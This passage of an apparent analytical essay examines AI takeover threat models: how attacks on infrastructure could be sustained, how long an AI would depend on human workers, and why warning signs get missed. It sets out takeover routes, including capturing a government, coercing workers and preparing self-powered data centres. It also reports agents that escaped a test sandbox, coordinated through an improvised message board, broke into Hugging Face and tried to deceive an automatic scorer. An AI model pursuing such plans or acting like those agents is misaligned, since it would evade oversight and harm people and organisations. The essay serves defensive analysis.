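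Bombing often damaged factory buildings more than the machines inside. In the last week of February 1944, Allied bombers dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on German aircraft factories, yet the German air force accepted more new planes in March than it had in January. The industry had spare capacity, and managers moved surviving machines into smaller workshops.

Synthetic oil plants, which made fuel from coal, were harder to disperse. Germany put up to 350,000 workers, many of them forced labourers, to work repairing and rebuilding the plants and constructing new ones underground. Workers at Leuna, the largest plant, made repairs quickly, but not quickly enough.

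| Attack on Leuna in 1944 | What happened next |
|---|---|
| 12 May | partial production after about 10 days |
| 28 May | partial production on 3 June, 75% of capacity by early July |
| 7 July | production after 2 days, 53% of capacity by 19 July |
| 20 July | production after 3 days, 35% of capacity by 27 July |
| 28 July to 7 October, seven attack dates | no production until 14 October |

The Leuna plant averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war, although workers kept repairing it. The Allies made 22 attacks and 6,552 bomber flights to achieve this. Similar attacks elsewhere cut Germany's output of synthetic fuel from 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 by September 1944. The survey concluded that "persistent re-attack was necessary" and that no single attack had permanently stopped an indispensable industry.

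Bombing sometimes did lasting damage to individual factories. The Opel truck plant at Brandenburg, for example, never recovered from one raid in August 1944. The US Strategic Bombing Survey judged that German power stations would have been slow to repair, but the Allies never made them a main target, partly because they wrongly believed the grid could make up for losses in one area with power from another. Attacks on the railways did the most damage to the economy as a whole. The number of freight wagons loaded each week fell from about 900,000 in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945, and factories that could still operate ran out of coal.

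These results probably make modern industry look tougher than it is. In the bombing of Germany, only about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, whereas Iranian missiles disabled two LNG units in about a day. Engineers also can't move an LNG unit into sheds, as the Germans did with their machine tools. On the other hand, modern defenders can learn from what happened in Germany and Ukraine.

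### The recovery of Japanese cities

American bombing destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 Japanese cities. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein compared each city's share of the population before and after the war to test whether such a shock could permanently change which cities were large. The worst-hit cities grew faster than the others after the war, whereas permanent damage would have kept them relatively smaller.

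Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports that city populations took about two decades to return to their pre-war trends. Even Hiroshima recovered, though the atomic bomb had killed at least a fifth of its people. In a later study of 114 cities, Davis and Weinstein found that a typical city also regained its share of manufacturing and even its former industries.

A city's population share can recover while its people remain poor. If bombs halved the population of every city in a country, each city would keep the same share of the total. The studies therefore measure how the pattern of cities recovered, not how soon people had houses or electricity again, and two decades would be a long time to wait for either.

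Even by this measure, cities don't always recover. Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm applied a similar test to Germany and found that West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones had, but East German cities did not. Allied bombers had hit both halves of the country, so the difference probably has more to do with what happened after the war. In Japan and West Germany, the bombing had stopped and people were largely free to rebuild where they wanted. Survivors of a successful AI takeover might still be under attack and not be free to rebuild where they want.

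### A rule for repeated attacks

A single strike gives defenders one set of repairs to finish. If the attacks continue, the amount of equipment out of service depends on how fast the attacker destroys it and how long each repair takes:

```
units out of service = units destroyed per month × months to repair each unit
```

Suppose an attacker destroys 5 transformers a month and each takes 30 months to replace. No replacements arrive during the first 30 months, so the number out of service climbs to 150. After that, 5 replacements arrive each month while the attacker destroys 5 more, so the number stays at 150.

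| Destroyed per month | Months to repair | Out of service in the steady state |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 150 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 |

Cutting repair time from 30 months to 6 helps as much as preventing four out of every five losses. A country with weak air defences might therefore do better to buy spare transformers than more interceptors, though it would eventually need both if the attacker kept destroying the spares. UNITED24 Media (2026) reports that in January 2026 a Ukrainian minister, Oleksii Sobolev, said in Davos that protecting energy infrastructure would be cheaper than rebuilding it. But Ukraine had too few air defence systems to protect it, and Russia kept destroying capacity that crews had just restored.

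The rule works only if the repair time stays the same as damage increases. That requires enough crews and parts to start work on every unit as it fails. When they can't keep up, the equipment out of service never settles at a steady level:

```
growth in units out of service per month = units destroyed per month − units repaired per month
```

Ukraine's losses in the winter of 2025–26 fit this pattern better. Over about six months, Russia damaged 9 GW (1.5 GW a month) and crews restored 4 GW (about 0.67 GW a month). The amount out of service therefore grew by about 0.83 GW a month, to 5 GW. At the same rates, it would have reached 10 GW after another six months. The attacks came in waves, so the actual growth was less steady, and the total may count some units more than once.

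Once there is a backlog, each newly damaged power station waits for those ahead of it. If 5 GW are already waiting and crews restore 0.67 GW a month, the next station to fail waits about seven and a half months before repairs begin, unless the government gives it priority.

### Why a long campaign needs factories

An attacker has to replace the weapons it uses, so faster repair reduces how many sites it can keep out of service and makes keeping them out more expensive. Suppose it can make 60 missiles a month, a third of them get past the defences, and it takes four hits to destroy a transformer site. It can then destroy 5 sites a month, and if each takes 30 months to restore, the number out of service will eventually level off at 150. If the defenders cut the repair time to 6 months, the attacker needs 300 missiles a month to keep 150 sites out.

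A stockpile can replace production for a while. With the same success rate, an attacker with 600 missiles and no factory could destroy 50 sites in a few days. If the defenders had enough crews and parts, they would have all 50 working again six months later, and the attacker would have no missiles left. But if the sites took 30 months to restore, the attacker might not need a second strike. An attacker that can't keep fighting therefore benefits most from long repair times.

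The historical campaigns consumed a large part of national economies. Britain devoted 40 to 50% of its war production to its air forces, and the United States 35%. Together they lost more than 40,000 aircraft in the European war, including those damaged beyond repair. *Chart of the week* (Léry Moffat, 2026) reports that Russia launched 4,442 drones, more than 140 a day, and 135 missiles at Ukraine in January 2026 alone, most of them at energy infrastructure. A force that had to hide its factories could hardly have supplied any of these campaigns.

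Cyberattacks are an exception, because an AI can reuse the same software. But each attack gives defenders a chance to find and fix the flaw or disconnect the equipment, as Braham did with its water system. To disrupt the same system for years, an AI would have to keep finding new flaws, which may be easier for it than producing missiles.

To keep destroying physical equipment, an AI would probably need weapons factories supplied with electricity, metals, fuel and spare parts. It might take these supplies from the same economy it was attacking. Bombing power stations could then stop its own production, and if it spared the stations it needed, defenders could destroy them or cut their power lines. It would also need workers or robots to run the factories and repair whatever the defenders hit.

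## How long AI will depend on human workers

An AI runs on computers, and people keep those computers working. They operate the power stations, repair the power lines, make replacement chips and deliver spare parts. An AI that destroyed the economy that does this work would therefore destroy its own supplies. It would lose electricity first, because data centres usually have backup generators but rarely more than a few days of fuel. Chips and buildings would fail over years.

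Some writers conclude that a misaligned AI would need to keep its human workers alive until machines could do their jobs. How much this protects people depends on how soon machines can do those jobs and on whether the AI would need to kill anyone to get what it wants.

### Why killing everyone might be suicide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, replied that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died tomorrow, nobody would run the power stations or replace their broken parts. AI chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains. Only a few companies can do each step. Their engineers learn much of it through apprenticeship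 and experience, and other organisations have found this expertise hard to copy.

A very capable AI might work out how to do everything itself, but it would have to test its replacement supply chain before relying on it. Suppose the chain has 50 essential steps and the AI is 99% sure that it can do each one. If the risks are independent, it has only a 61% chance of getting all 50 right the first time. It could correct some mistakes later, but only while its stocks of chips and parts lasted. Even robots with excellent hands would need practice, just as people do before they can repair a chipmaking machine.

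Running the tests could also expose the AI. AI Impacts argues that it would be much easier to notice an AI making chips or maintaining its own grid than to tell whether it was lying about its goals. But people might ask the AI to run the tests. The essay's example is a request to design self-copying space probes, which it calls obviously dangerous. A chipmaker that wanted to run a plant without a night shift would be paying for part of the same test, and few people would find that alarming.

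This argument applies only to an AI that has long-term goals and so needs to survive. AI Impacts notes that an AI without such goals would also have less reason to seize power. That is true of many short-term goals, but some harmful goals do not require the AI to survive. An AI whose only goal was to minimise future human pollution could kill everyone and then shut down, so its dependence on human workers would not protect them.

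A reader of the essay objected in a comment that it lists an AI's problems without seriously trying to solve them from the AI's point of view. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days and thought the interesting question was how many.

### What a self-sufficient AI would have to do

In a January 2026 post, Cotra counted an AI as self-sufficient only if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely without people. An AI that lasted ten years on leftover equipment and then stopped would not qualify.

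| Task | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Stay switched on | robots maintain, repair and eventually replace power equipment, chips and buildings |
| Make copies without new hardware | AI systems write more efficient code or train smaller models, so that more copies fit on the same chips |
| Make copies with new hardware | robots mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print circuits on them, and build data centres and power stations |
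| Keep growing | AI systems find new materials and energy sources, cope with their own heat and pollution, and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms |

An AI might be able to do all this and still not be self-sufficient, because people hadn't yet put it in charge of the necessary machines. If people were still building and repairing the power stations when they died, the electricity might fail before the AI could make enough robots. Cotra expects this gap between ability and use to last no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own work and face less regulation than businesses that sell to the public. This argument is more convincing for software and chip design than for mines and power grids, where buyers already wait years for a large transformer.

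Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years, and more likely than not will within ten, by early 2036. Before that, there would probably be a period when robots did most of the work but nobody knew whether they could manage without the few remaining human workers.

### The debate between Cotra and Lee

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, expects AI self-sufficiency to take much longer. In their debate in Asterisk, he put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10% and the chance of it never happening at 10 to 20%. His median estimate was 50 years.

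Part of the disagreement is about why humanoid robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main problem is their brains, which better AI could fix. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, mentioned the possible reply that robot hands might use substitutes, just as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

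Lee thinks durability is an even bigger obstacle. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a person can work for decades. If robots have to repair one another, the burden is easy to calculate:

```
share of robot labour spent on repairs = hours per repair ÷ hours worked between breakdowns
```

If repairing a robot takes 20 hours of robot work and each robot works 100 hours between breakdowns, the robots spend a fifth of their working time on repairs. If each robot works only 10 hours between breakdowns, they can't keep up with the repairs even if they do nothing else.

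They also disagree about *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that workers have but never write down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a generally intelligent AI could recover the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. Lee doubts that the profit would be so large, since chip plants have probably automated most of their routine work already. Cotra replies that demand for AI chips is growing faster than the industry can build plants, so companies will want anything that helps them expand.

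The last few tasks may be the hardest to automate. Lee expects companies to use specialised machines for 95 to 99% of a job and hire people for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot bolted to the floor. These workers would have to be spread around the world, because someone has to be at a mine in Chile when its machinery jams. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these tasks, much as AI models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time.

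Lee's main evidence for a slow transition comes from earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well and, he wrote, seemed about to spread everywhere, but they haven't. Waymo's self-driving cars handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix. Lee therefore expects the move from a prototype that matches a person to 100 million or a billion affordable robots to take 10 to 20 years. Both examples involve companies that had to make a profit and satisfy regulators, so they are better evidence about ordinary business than about what an AI in control of a government could do.

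Cotra also thinks robots might be unnecessary, because a superintelligent AI could direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that sufficiently clever AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades.

Despite the gap between their forecasts, they largely agree about what to watch over the next two or three years.

| | Would suggest an earlier date | Would suggest a later date |
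|---|---|---|
| Cotra | better robot hands, rising production of humanoids, more automation in making chips and electricity | stagnation in general-purpose robotics, little new automation in chips and electricity |
| Lee | a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, with lower costs and easier repairs | rapid progress in robotics but few humanoids |

If specialised machines spread quickly but humanoids didn't, Cotra would count it as progress, while Lee would take it as a sign that people remained essential. Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines with bigger knobs.

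### How many robots companies are making

On Lee's test, the figures for 2026 favour Cotra. Companies shipped a little over 13,000 humanoids in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia's figures in Fortune (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 and forecasts more than 50,000 for the year. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026) reports a count of nearly 25,000 by another research firm, IDC. 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports a Chinese industry body's much higher figure of more than 40,000 from China alone, though that body may be using a broader definition of a humanoid.

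Few of these robots do the kind of work that would keep an AI running. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% went to entertainment, research or collecting training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, together about 4,000 robots. By the end of September the year's total had passed 38,000, but factory and warehouse projects were still proofs of concept, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Theme parks, shops and reception desks accounted for most of the growth.

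Prices are also falling, and robot hands are improving. IDC's average price fell from $37,000 to $29,600, although buyers choosing smaller models may explain part of the fall. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026) reports that AgiLink, a spin-off of the largest humanoid maker, has produced more than 15,000 robot hands and now offers one with touch sensing over its whole surface. That addresses part of Brooks's complaint, though the sensing may not be as sensitive as skin.

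There is much less public evidence on the durability of humanoid robots. According to *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot told the Global Times that building a prototype, mass-producing it and maintaining it over the long term are entirely separate challenges. Shipment figures measure only mass production.

Some arithmetic shows how much durability matters. Suppose companies make 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year, reaching 800,000 in 2030, close to IDC's forecast of 750,000. Suppose also that an AI needs 10 million robots working at once.

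| Working life of each robot | First year that ends with 10 million working |
|---|---|
| unlimited | 2033 |
| one year | 2034 |
| one month | 2038 |
| one week | 2040 |

If robots last one year instead of for ever, the result is delayed by only a year, because recent production makes up most of the total. But if they last only a week, factories would have to make about 800 million a year by 2040, roughly nine times the number of motor vehicles the world makes now. Growth would probably stop long before that. Robots therefore need to last months or years, which is much easier to achieve than the decades of a human working life. All the dates also assume robots that can do the necessary work, which most of today's can't.

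### The queue for chipmaking machines

Production of chipmaking equipment is growing much more slowly. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print tiny circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and buyers wait more than a year for delivery, according to *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026). ASML sold 17 EUV machines between July and September 2026 and plans to raise output of the main type by 30% in 2027, to about 85 machines.

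ASML expects supply to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, and customers are already discussing orders for 2029 and 2030. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports that the company had planned to reach 110 machines a year by 2028 and is considering perhaps a dozen more. The first phase of its new campus won't open until 2029.

These figures support Lee's view that physical industries expand slowly even when profits are enormous. If robot output doubles every year while output of EUV machines grows by 30% a year, EUV output takes more than two and a half years to double. An AI that wanted its own advanced chip plant would have to join the queue for EUV machines and then wait for the plant, which usually takes two to four years to build.

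But a long queue for new machines would slow an AI's growth more than it would threaten its survival. The machines that ASML has already delivered would still exist if people died, though they would need maintenance. An AI that didn't have to compete on cost could also use simpler methods. For example, it could draw circuits with beams of electrons, which is far too slow for today's chip companies but needs less complicated equipment.

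### Whether existing machines could last long enough

Critics of the suicide argument reply that an AI wouldn't have to replace the whole economy on the first day. If everyone died, an enormous stock of chips, solar panels, vehicles and spare parts would remain. In the simplest version of this reply, the AI starts with one chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels to run more copies of the AI, and build more robots from scrap. Solar panels can last about 30 years, and with no people left to resist, the AI wouldn't need to hurry.

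Suppose an AI had 10 million chips, lost 15% of those remaining each year, and needed 1 million to run the rebuilding. It would have about 14 years to start making replacements. If better software meant it needed only 100,000 chips, it would have about 28 years. Cotra expects such software gains to run out eventually, but they could first give the AI much more time.

Electricity would be the more urgent problem. A grid that nobody operates may collapse within days, and a large AI system can't easily switch to scattered rooftop solar panels. An AI could avoid this by preparing at least one data centre with its own power station, fuel or batteries, and spare parts. Technology companies already build power supplies for their data centres, so such a project would look normal. That data centre, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people might be enough to rebuild from.

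If the critics are right, the danger begins when a small group of robots can repair itself and expand, which could happen many years before robots have replaced most workers. Those robots don't exist yet, and the rebuilding plan would remain risky until the AI had tested it. An AI in a secure position would have good reason to wait, though one in a hurry might accept the risk.

### Keeping people at work

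An AI could also avoid the problem by sparing the workers it depends on. AI Impacts doubts that an AI could enslave or persuade everyone with the relevant skills, because these people are more numerous and more widely spread than a small group of allies chosen for their sympathies.

But most workers wouldn't need persuading. A grid engineer who disliked the new government would probably still go to work if the wages bought food and a strike would cut off the local hospital. Coercion can also work, at least for a time. Germany used forced labourers to repair its oil plants. Workers would keep some power because they could strike or sabotage the machines, but to use it, large numbers of them would have to act together while an AI watched their messages and controlled their pay.

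Lee describes an extreme version in Asterisk, in which people wearing cameras and earpieces do the physical work and an AI with the necessary knowledge tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace people at a reasonable cost. He also thinks it would take tens of millions of people, and hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

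*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a plan that begins with human cooperation. An AI first takes power in one country, perhaps by advising a politician who wins an election, running an electronic system of government or staging a coup. It then builds its robots there before attacking other countries. The AI would still depend on people when it gained control, but it could use the government's money, laws and secrecy to build the robots. Cotra agrees that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control while people still did essential physical work.

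Self-sufficiency would not make extinction certain either. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* accepts that an AI's growing industry would eventually kill everyone if the AI had no motive to keep people alive. But keeping them alive would take very little of such an AI's resources, so even a weak motive might be enough.

### How many people AI needs

An AI could become much harder to resist well before AI reaches self-sufficiency, the point at which it needs no people at all. Cotra therefore wants researchers to measure how many people AI depends on and track the number as it falls. She guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. To measure the number, researchers would have to go through the production of chips and electricity step by step and record what people do and what machines do.

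An AI that needs 10 million workers needs something like a functioning country, and many different groups could interrupt its supplies, whereas one that needs 1,000 could house and guard them all on one site. Cotra argues in Asterisk that once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to support an AI takeover.

The total number of workers would be misleading without information about their skills and locations. A thousand untrained workers would be easy to replace, especially if an AI could direct the replacements through earpieces, but a thousand experts in 40 countries could stop production by leaving if each were the only person who understood a particular machine. Cotra also suggests watching for AI systems that try to reduce their dependence on human workers, since an AI attempting a takeover soon would have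 to take steps to do so.

An AI could cause temporary disruption without first replacing human workers. It could black out a region that didn't power its own computers, or attack water plants and freezers anywhere, while human crews elsewhere kept it running. Its dependence on workers would restrict how it could cause a lasting loss of human control. It would have to spare the grids and chip plants it relied on and keep their workers on the job, so it would probably do better to take over a government than to wreck a country. But it wouldn't have to wait until robots could replace those workers.

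An AI's dependence on human workers could delay human extinction for a long time, provided that the AI aims to survive and won't gamble on rebuilding from what is left after an attack. On Cotra's forecast the delay would probably end by 2036, and on Lee's median it would last until the 2070s. The delay helps defenders only while they can still limit what AI systems control, and an AI could take that ability away years before it could manage without human workers.

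## Whether slow preparation is noticed and acted on

If a misaligned AI needed years to prepare an attack, defenders would have time to respond. That time would help only if someone saw what the AI was doing, and people with authority understood that it was dangerous and then acted. Defenders have failed at each of these steps, sometimes after succeeding at the earlier ones.

The warning-time formula subtracts the delay before recognition from the preparation time. That delay has two parts:

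```
delay before recognition = time until someone sees the activity
                         + time until people with authority understand it
```

More satellites or better monitoring software can shorten the first part but may do nothing for the second.

### Three preparations that stayed hidden and one that did not

On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones attacked several Russian airfields, one of them more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Ukraine said its 117 drones had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 had been hit. President Zelensky said the operation had taken a year, six months and nine days from the start of planning. Russia seems to have had no warning before the drones arrived.

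The Soviet Union hid a much larger project for much longer. After signing the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, it greatly expanded its programme to make them, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions but learned its scale only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain.

In May 2023, Microsoft exposed a group of hackers it calls Volt Typhoon. The American government says the group works for the Chinese state, which China denies. In February 2024, American agencies reported that the group had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, and judged that it was preparing to disrupt them in a future crisis.

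Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine were much easier to see. Russia massed troops near the border in spring 2021, announced a withdrawal, and began a second build-up that autumn. American intelligence officials warned President Biden of a possible invasion in October, and newspapers reported the warning in early December. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

| Preparation | Length | When outsiders discovered it |
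|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's drone operation | about 18 months | 1 June 2025, the day of the attack |
| Soviet biological weapons after the 1972 treaty | about 16 years before the defection | suspected from 1979, scale known from October 1989 |
| Volt Typhoon | at least 5 years in some networks | May 2023, with no destructive attack so far |
| Russia's build-up | about 11 months from the first troop movements | autumn 2021, about 4 months before the invasion |

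Size partly explains why some preparations were noticed and others were not. Russia assembled as many as 190,000 people near Ukraine, with tanks and field hospitals, and commercial satellites photographed them. But the Soviet biological weapons programme was also large, and a laboratory looks much the same from above regardless of what its staff are growing. Volt Typhoon worked inside computer networks, where satellites could not observe it.

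An AI that broke into control systems and waited would resemble Volt Typhoon much more than the Russian army. Small targets might never notice it. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos testified that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks effectively (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

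Four cases can't show how often secret preparations succeed, because nobody can count the ones that are still secret and governments often keep quiet about those they have stopped. The Soviet Union also had closed borders and its own secret police, whereas an AI working inside an open economy would be surrounded by journalists, tax inspectors and competitors.

### Signals and noise

Even when defenders have the evidence, they may not recognise it. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter distinguished *signals*, clues that point to a particular danger, from *noise*, the irrelevant or misleading information around them. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and the government had plenty of signals. It also had a great deal of noise, including evidence that Japan would attack South-East Asia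 or the Soviet Union instead. The relevant clues stood out only after the attack, when people knew which ones to look for.

Commanders in Hawaii received a war warning ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The army commander thought the main danger was sabotage, so he had aircraft parked close together to make them easier to guard, which left them more vulnerable to bombing. On the morning of the attack, radar operators detected the Japanese planes about 50 minutes before the first bombs fell. They told an officer, who assumed the planes were American bombers due from California.

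Outsiders also saw evidence of the Soviet programme. In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Outsiders had the evidence within about a year, but spent another decade arguing about what it meant. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, while the Soviet government blamed infected meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible at the time, but later led the team that reached the city in 1992 and went on to disprove it.

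An AI's preparations could be harder to interpret than these, because people want factories, robots and laboratories anyway. Unlike a Japanese fleet north of Hawaii, a robot factory has a peaceful reason to be almost anywhere, and it may supply customers until an AI uses it for something else. The RAND team's indicators have the same weakness.

An example with invented numbers shows how badly noise can hamper detection. Suppose a country has 1,000 highly automated factories and a misaligned AI is preparing to misuse one of them. Inspectors have a test that flags 90% of dangerous sites and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. They then apply a second and a third test, equally accurate and independent of the first, to the factories still under suspicion.

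| Tests that flagged the factory | Harmless factories still under suspicion, on average | Chance that the dangerous one is still among them | Chance that a given suspect is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 50 | 90% | 2% |
| two | 2.5 | 81% | 24% |
| three | 0.1 | 73% | 85% |

Nearly all the factories that one test flags as suspect are harmless. After three tests, the inspectors can be fairly confident about any factory they accuse, but there is a 27% chance that they have cleared the dangerous one. If each test takes four months, the three tests also use up a year of warning time. No test of how the factory behaves would detect an AI that did nothing unusual there until it attacked.

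### Why warning often fails to produce a response

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the leaders who receive intelligence make the worst mistakes more often than the people who collect or analyse it. In later work on surprise attacks, he found that the victims usually had some warning but failed to respond in time.

Betts gives several reasons why leaders may not act on warning signs. Evidence tends to arrive in small pieces, none of which seems to justify drastic action. Responding costs money, and a country that mobilises its army may provoke the war it fears. False alarms also make leaders less willing to respond the next time. Israel mobilised part of its forces in May 1973, when Egypt seemed ready to attack, and no war came. When similar signs appeared that autumn, the head of military intelligence thought war unlikely,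 and the government ordered full mobilisation only on the morning of 6 October, hours before Egypt and Syria attacked.

A country can't avoid intelligence failures just by reacting to weaker evidence, because it would then have more false alarms, which would cost money and damage its credibility. Betts therefore considered some failures inevitable and advised governments to plan for surprise.

When a possible loss is enormous, though, a response can be worthwhile even if the threat is probably not real:

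```
respond if: probability of the threat × loss the response would prevent > cost of responding
```

Suppose closing a factory for inspection costs $100 million and would prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe if the factory is the dangerous one. The inspection pays for itself if the chance of danger is above 0.001%, so the inspectors in the earlier example should close all 51 factories that fail the first test. But the owners of the 50 harmless factories will complain immediately, and nobody will be able to show that a catastrophe was prevented. After thirty inspections that found nothing, a minister might well stop ordering them.

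The 2021 warning that Russia might invade Ukraine had mixed results. The United States and Britain believed it and sent anti-tank missiles, which helped Ukraine defend Kyiv. French and German officials doubted that Russia would launch a full invasion, and Ukraine's government declared a state of emergency only the day before it began. Four months' warning was enough to deliver existing missiles, but not to build the air defences that Ukraine still lacked years later.

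### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents prepared and carried out a computer attack that no person had ordered. They broke into Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. The attack did no physical damage, and the agents were trying to cheat in a test, not to gain power. But OpenAI, which ran the agents, had records of their reasoning and actions, and several of its staff saw warning signs weeks earlier. The case is therefore more useful than most for examining the later steps, interpreting warning signs and acting on them.

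OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to a technical report by the company, the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. The agents were meant to work separately, without direct internet access and with some of the usual safeguards off. Agents that got stuck began leaving notes for one another in a service that supplied them with software, and then exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet.

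Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of these agents joined the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July.

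It took longer to establish why the agents broke in. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said they had done so to get the answers to the test. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many already had a way to produce the answers but believed the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

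The signs that OpenAI saw before it understood the attack were as follows.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| late May | agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | the leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | an alert about agents scanning the research network, which responders traced to the test and the message board | on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
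| 5 July | agents had taken administrator control of the software service | engineers rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | responders began stopping the test within six hours and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

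OpenAI got the alert on 19 July because agents were by then attacking its own systems, not because it had noticed the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had detected it earlier. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days before OpenAI's alert, reports that AI-assisted detection first revealed the attack.

The response on 5 July illustrates Wohlstetter's problem. The engineers found and fixed a serious fault, and the repair happened to wipe the message board. But they treated it as a software fault, when the more important fact was that agents had learned to cooperate and get around restrictions. By 8 July the agents had built a new board and got back onto the internet. OpenAI now admits that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. This account of the missed signals comes from the company itself, because Wijk and colleagues did not examine how it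 had responded.

The agents also made little effort to hide from people. Liu reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating, but in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer. OpenAI missed the preparation even though its staff could have read about it in the agents' messages, so an AI that tried to deceive people could be considerably harder to catch.

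### What the incident means for the warning-time formula

The first message on the board dates from 12 May, and the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Preparation lasted 60 days if the whole period between those dates counts. That is a generous count, since nothing suggests that any agent was planning the attack in May, but during those weeks agents learned the methods they later used.

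The response time is easier to measure. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took about a day to block the test completely and six days to stop all use of the model that had led the attack.

| If OpenAI had recognised the threat on | Warning time before 11 July | Time to block the test (1 day)? | Time to stop all use of the model (6 days)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 46 days | yes | yes |
| 27 June | 14 days | yes | yes |
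| 5 July | 6 days | yes | only just |
| 19 July, as happened | none, 8 days late | no | no |

OpenAI could therefore have prevented the attack by acting on any of the first three dates. It had the evidence and could respond quickly. Almost all of the delay came from not understanding that evidence, so a faster shutdown procedure would not have helped unless OpenAI had also understood it sooner.

Anthropic did not notice that its Claude models had broken into real organisations until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for up to three months,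 and the search took two days to find it. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

People still disagree about how to interpret the incident. Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher and a member of an OpenAI advisory council, who blames negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do in a badly secured environment. OpenAI calls the incident a warning shot. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators agrees and adds that it might be the last warning people get.

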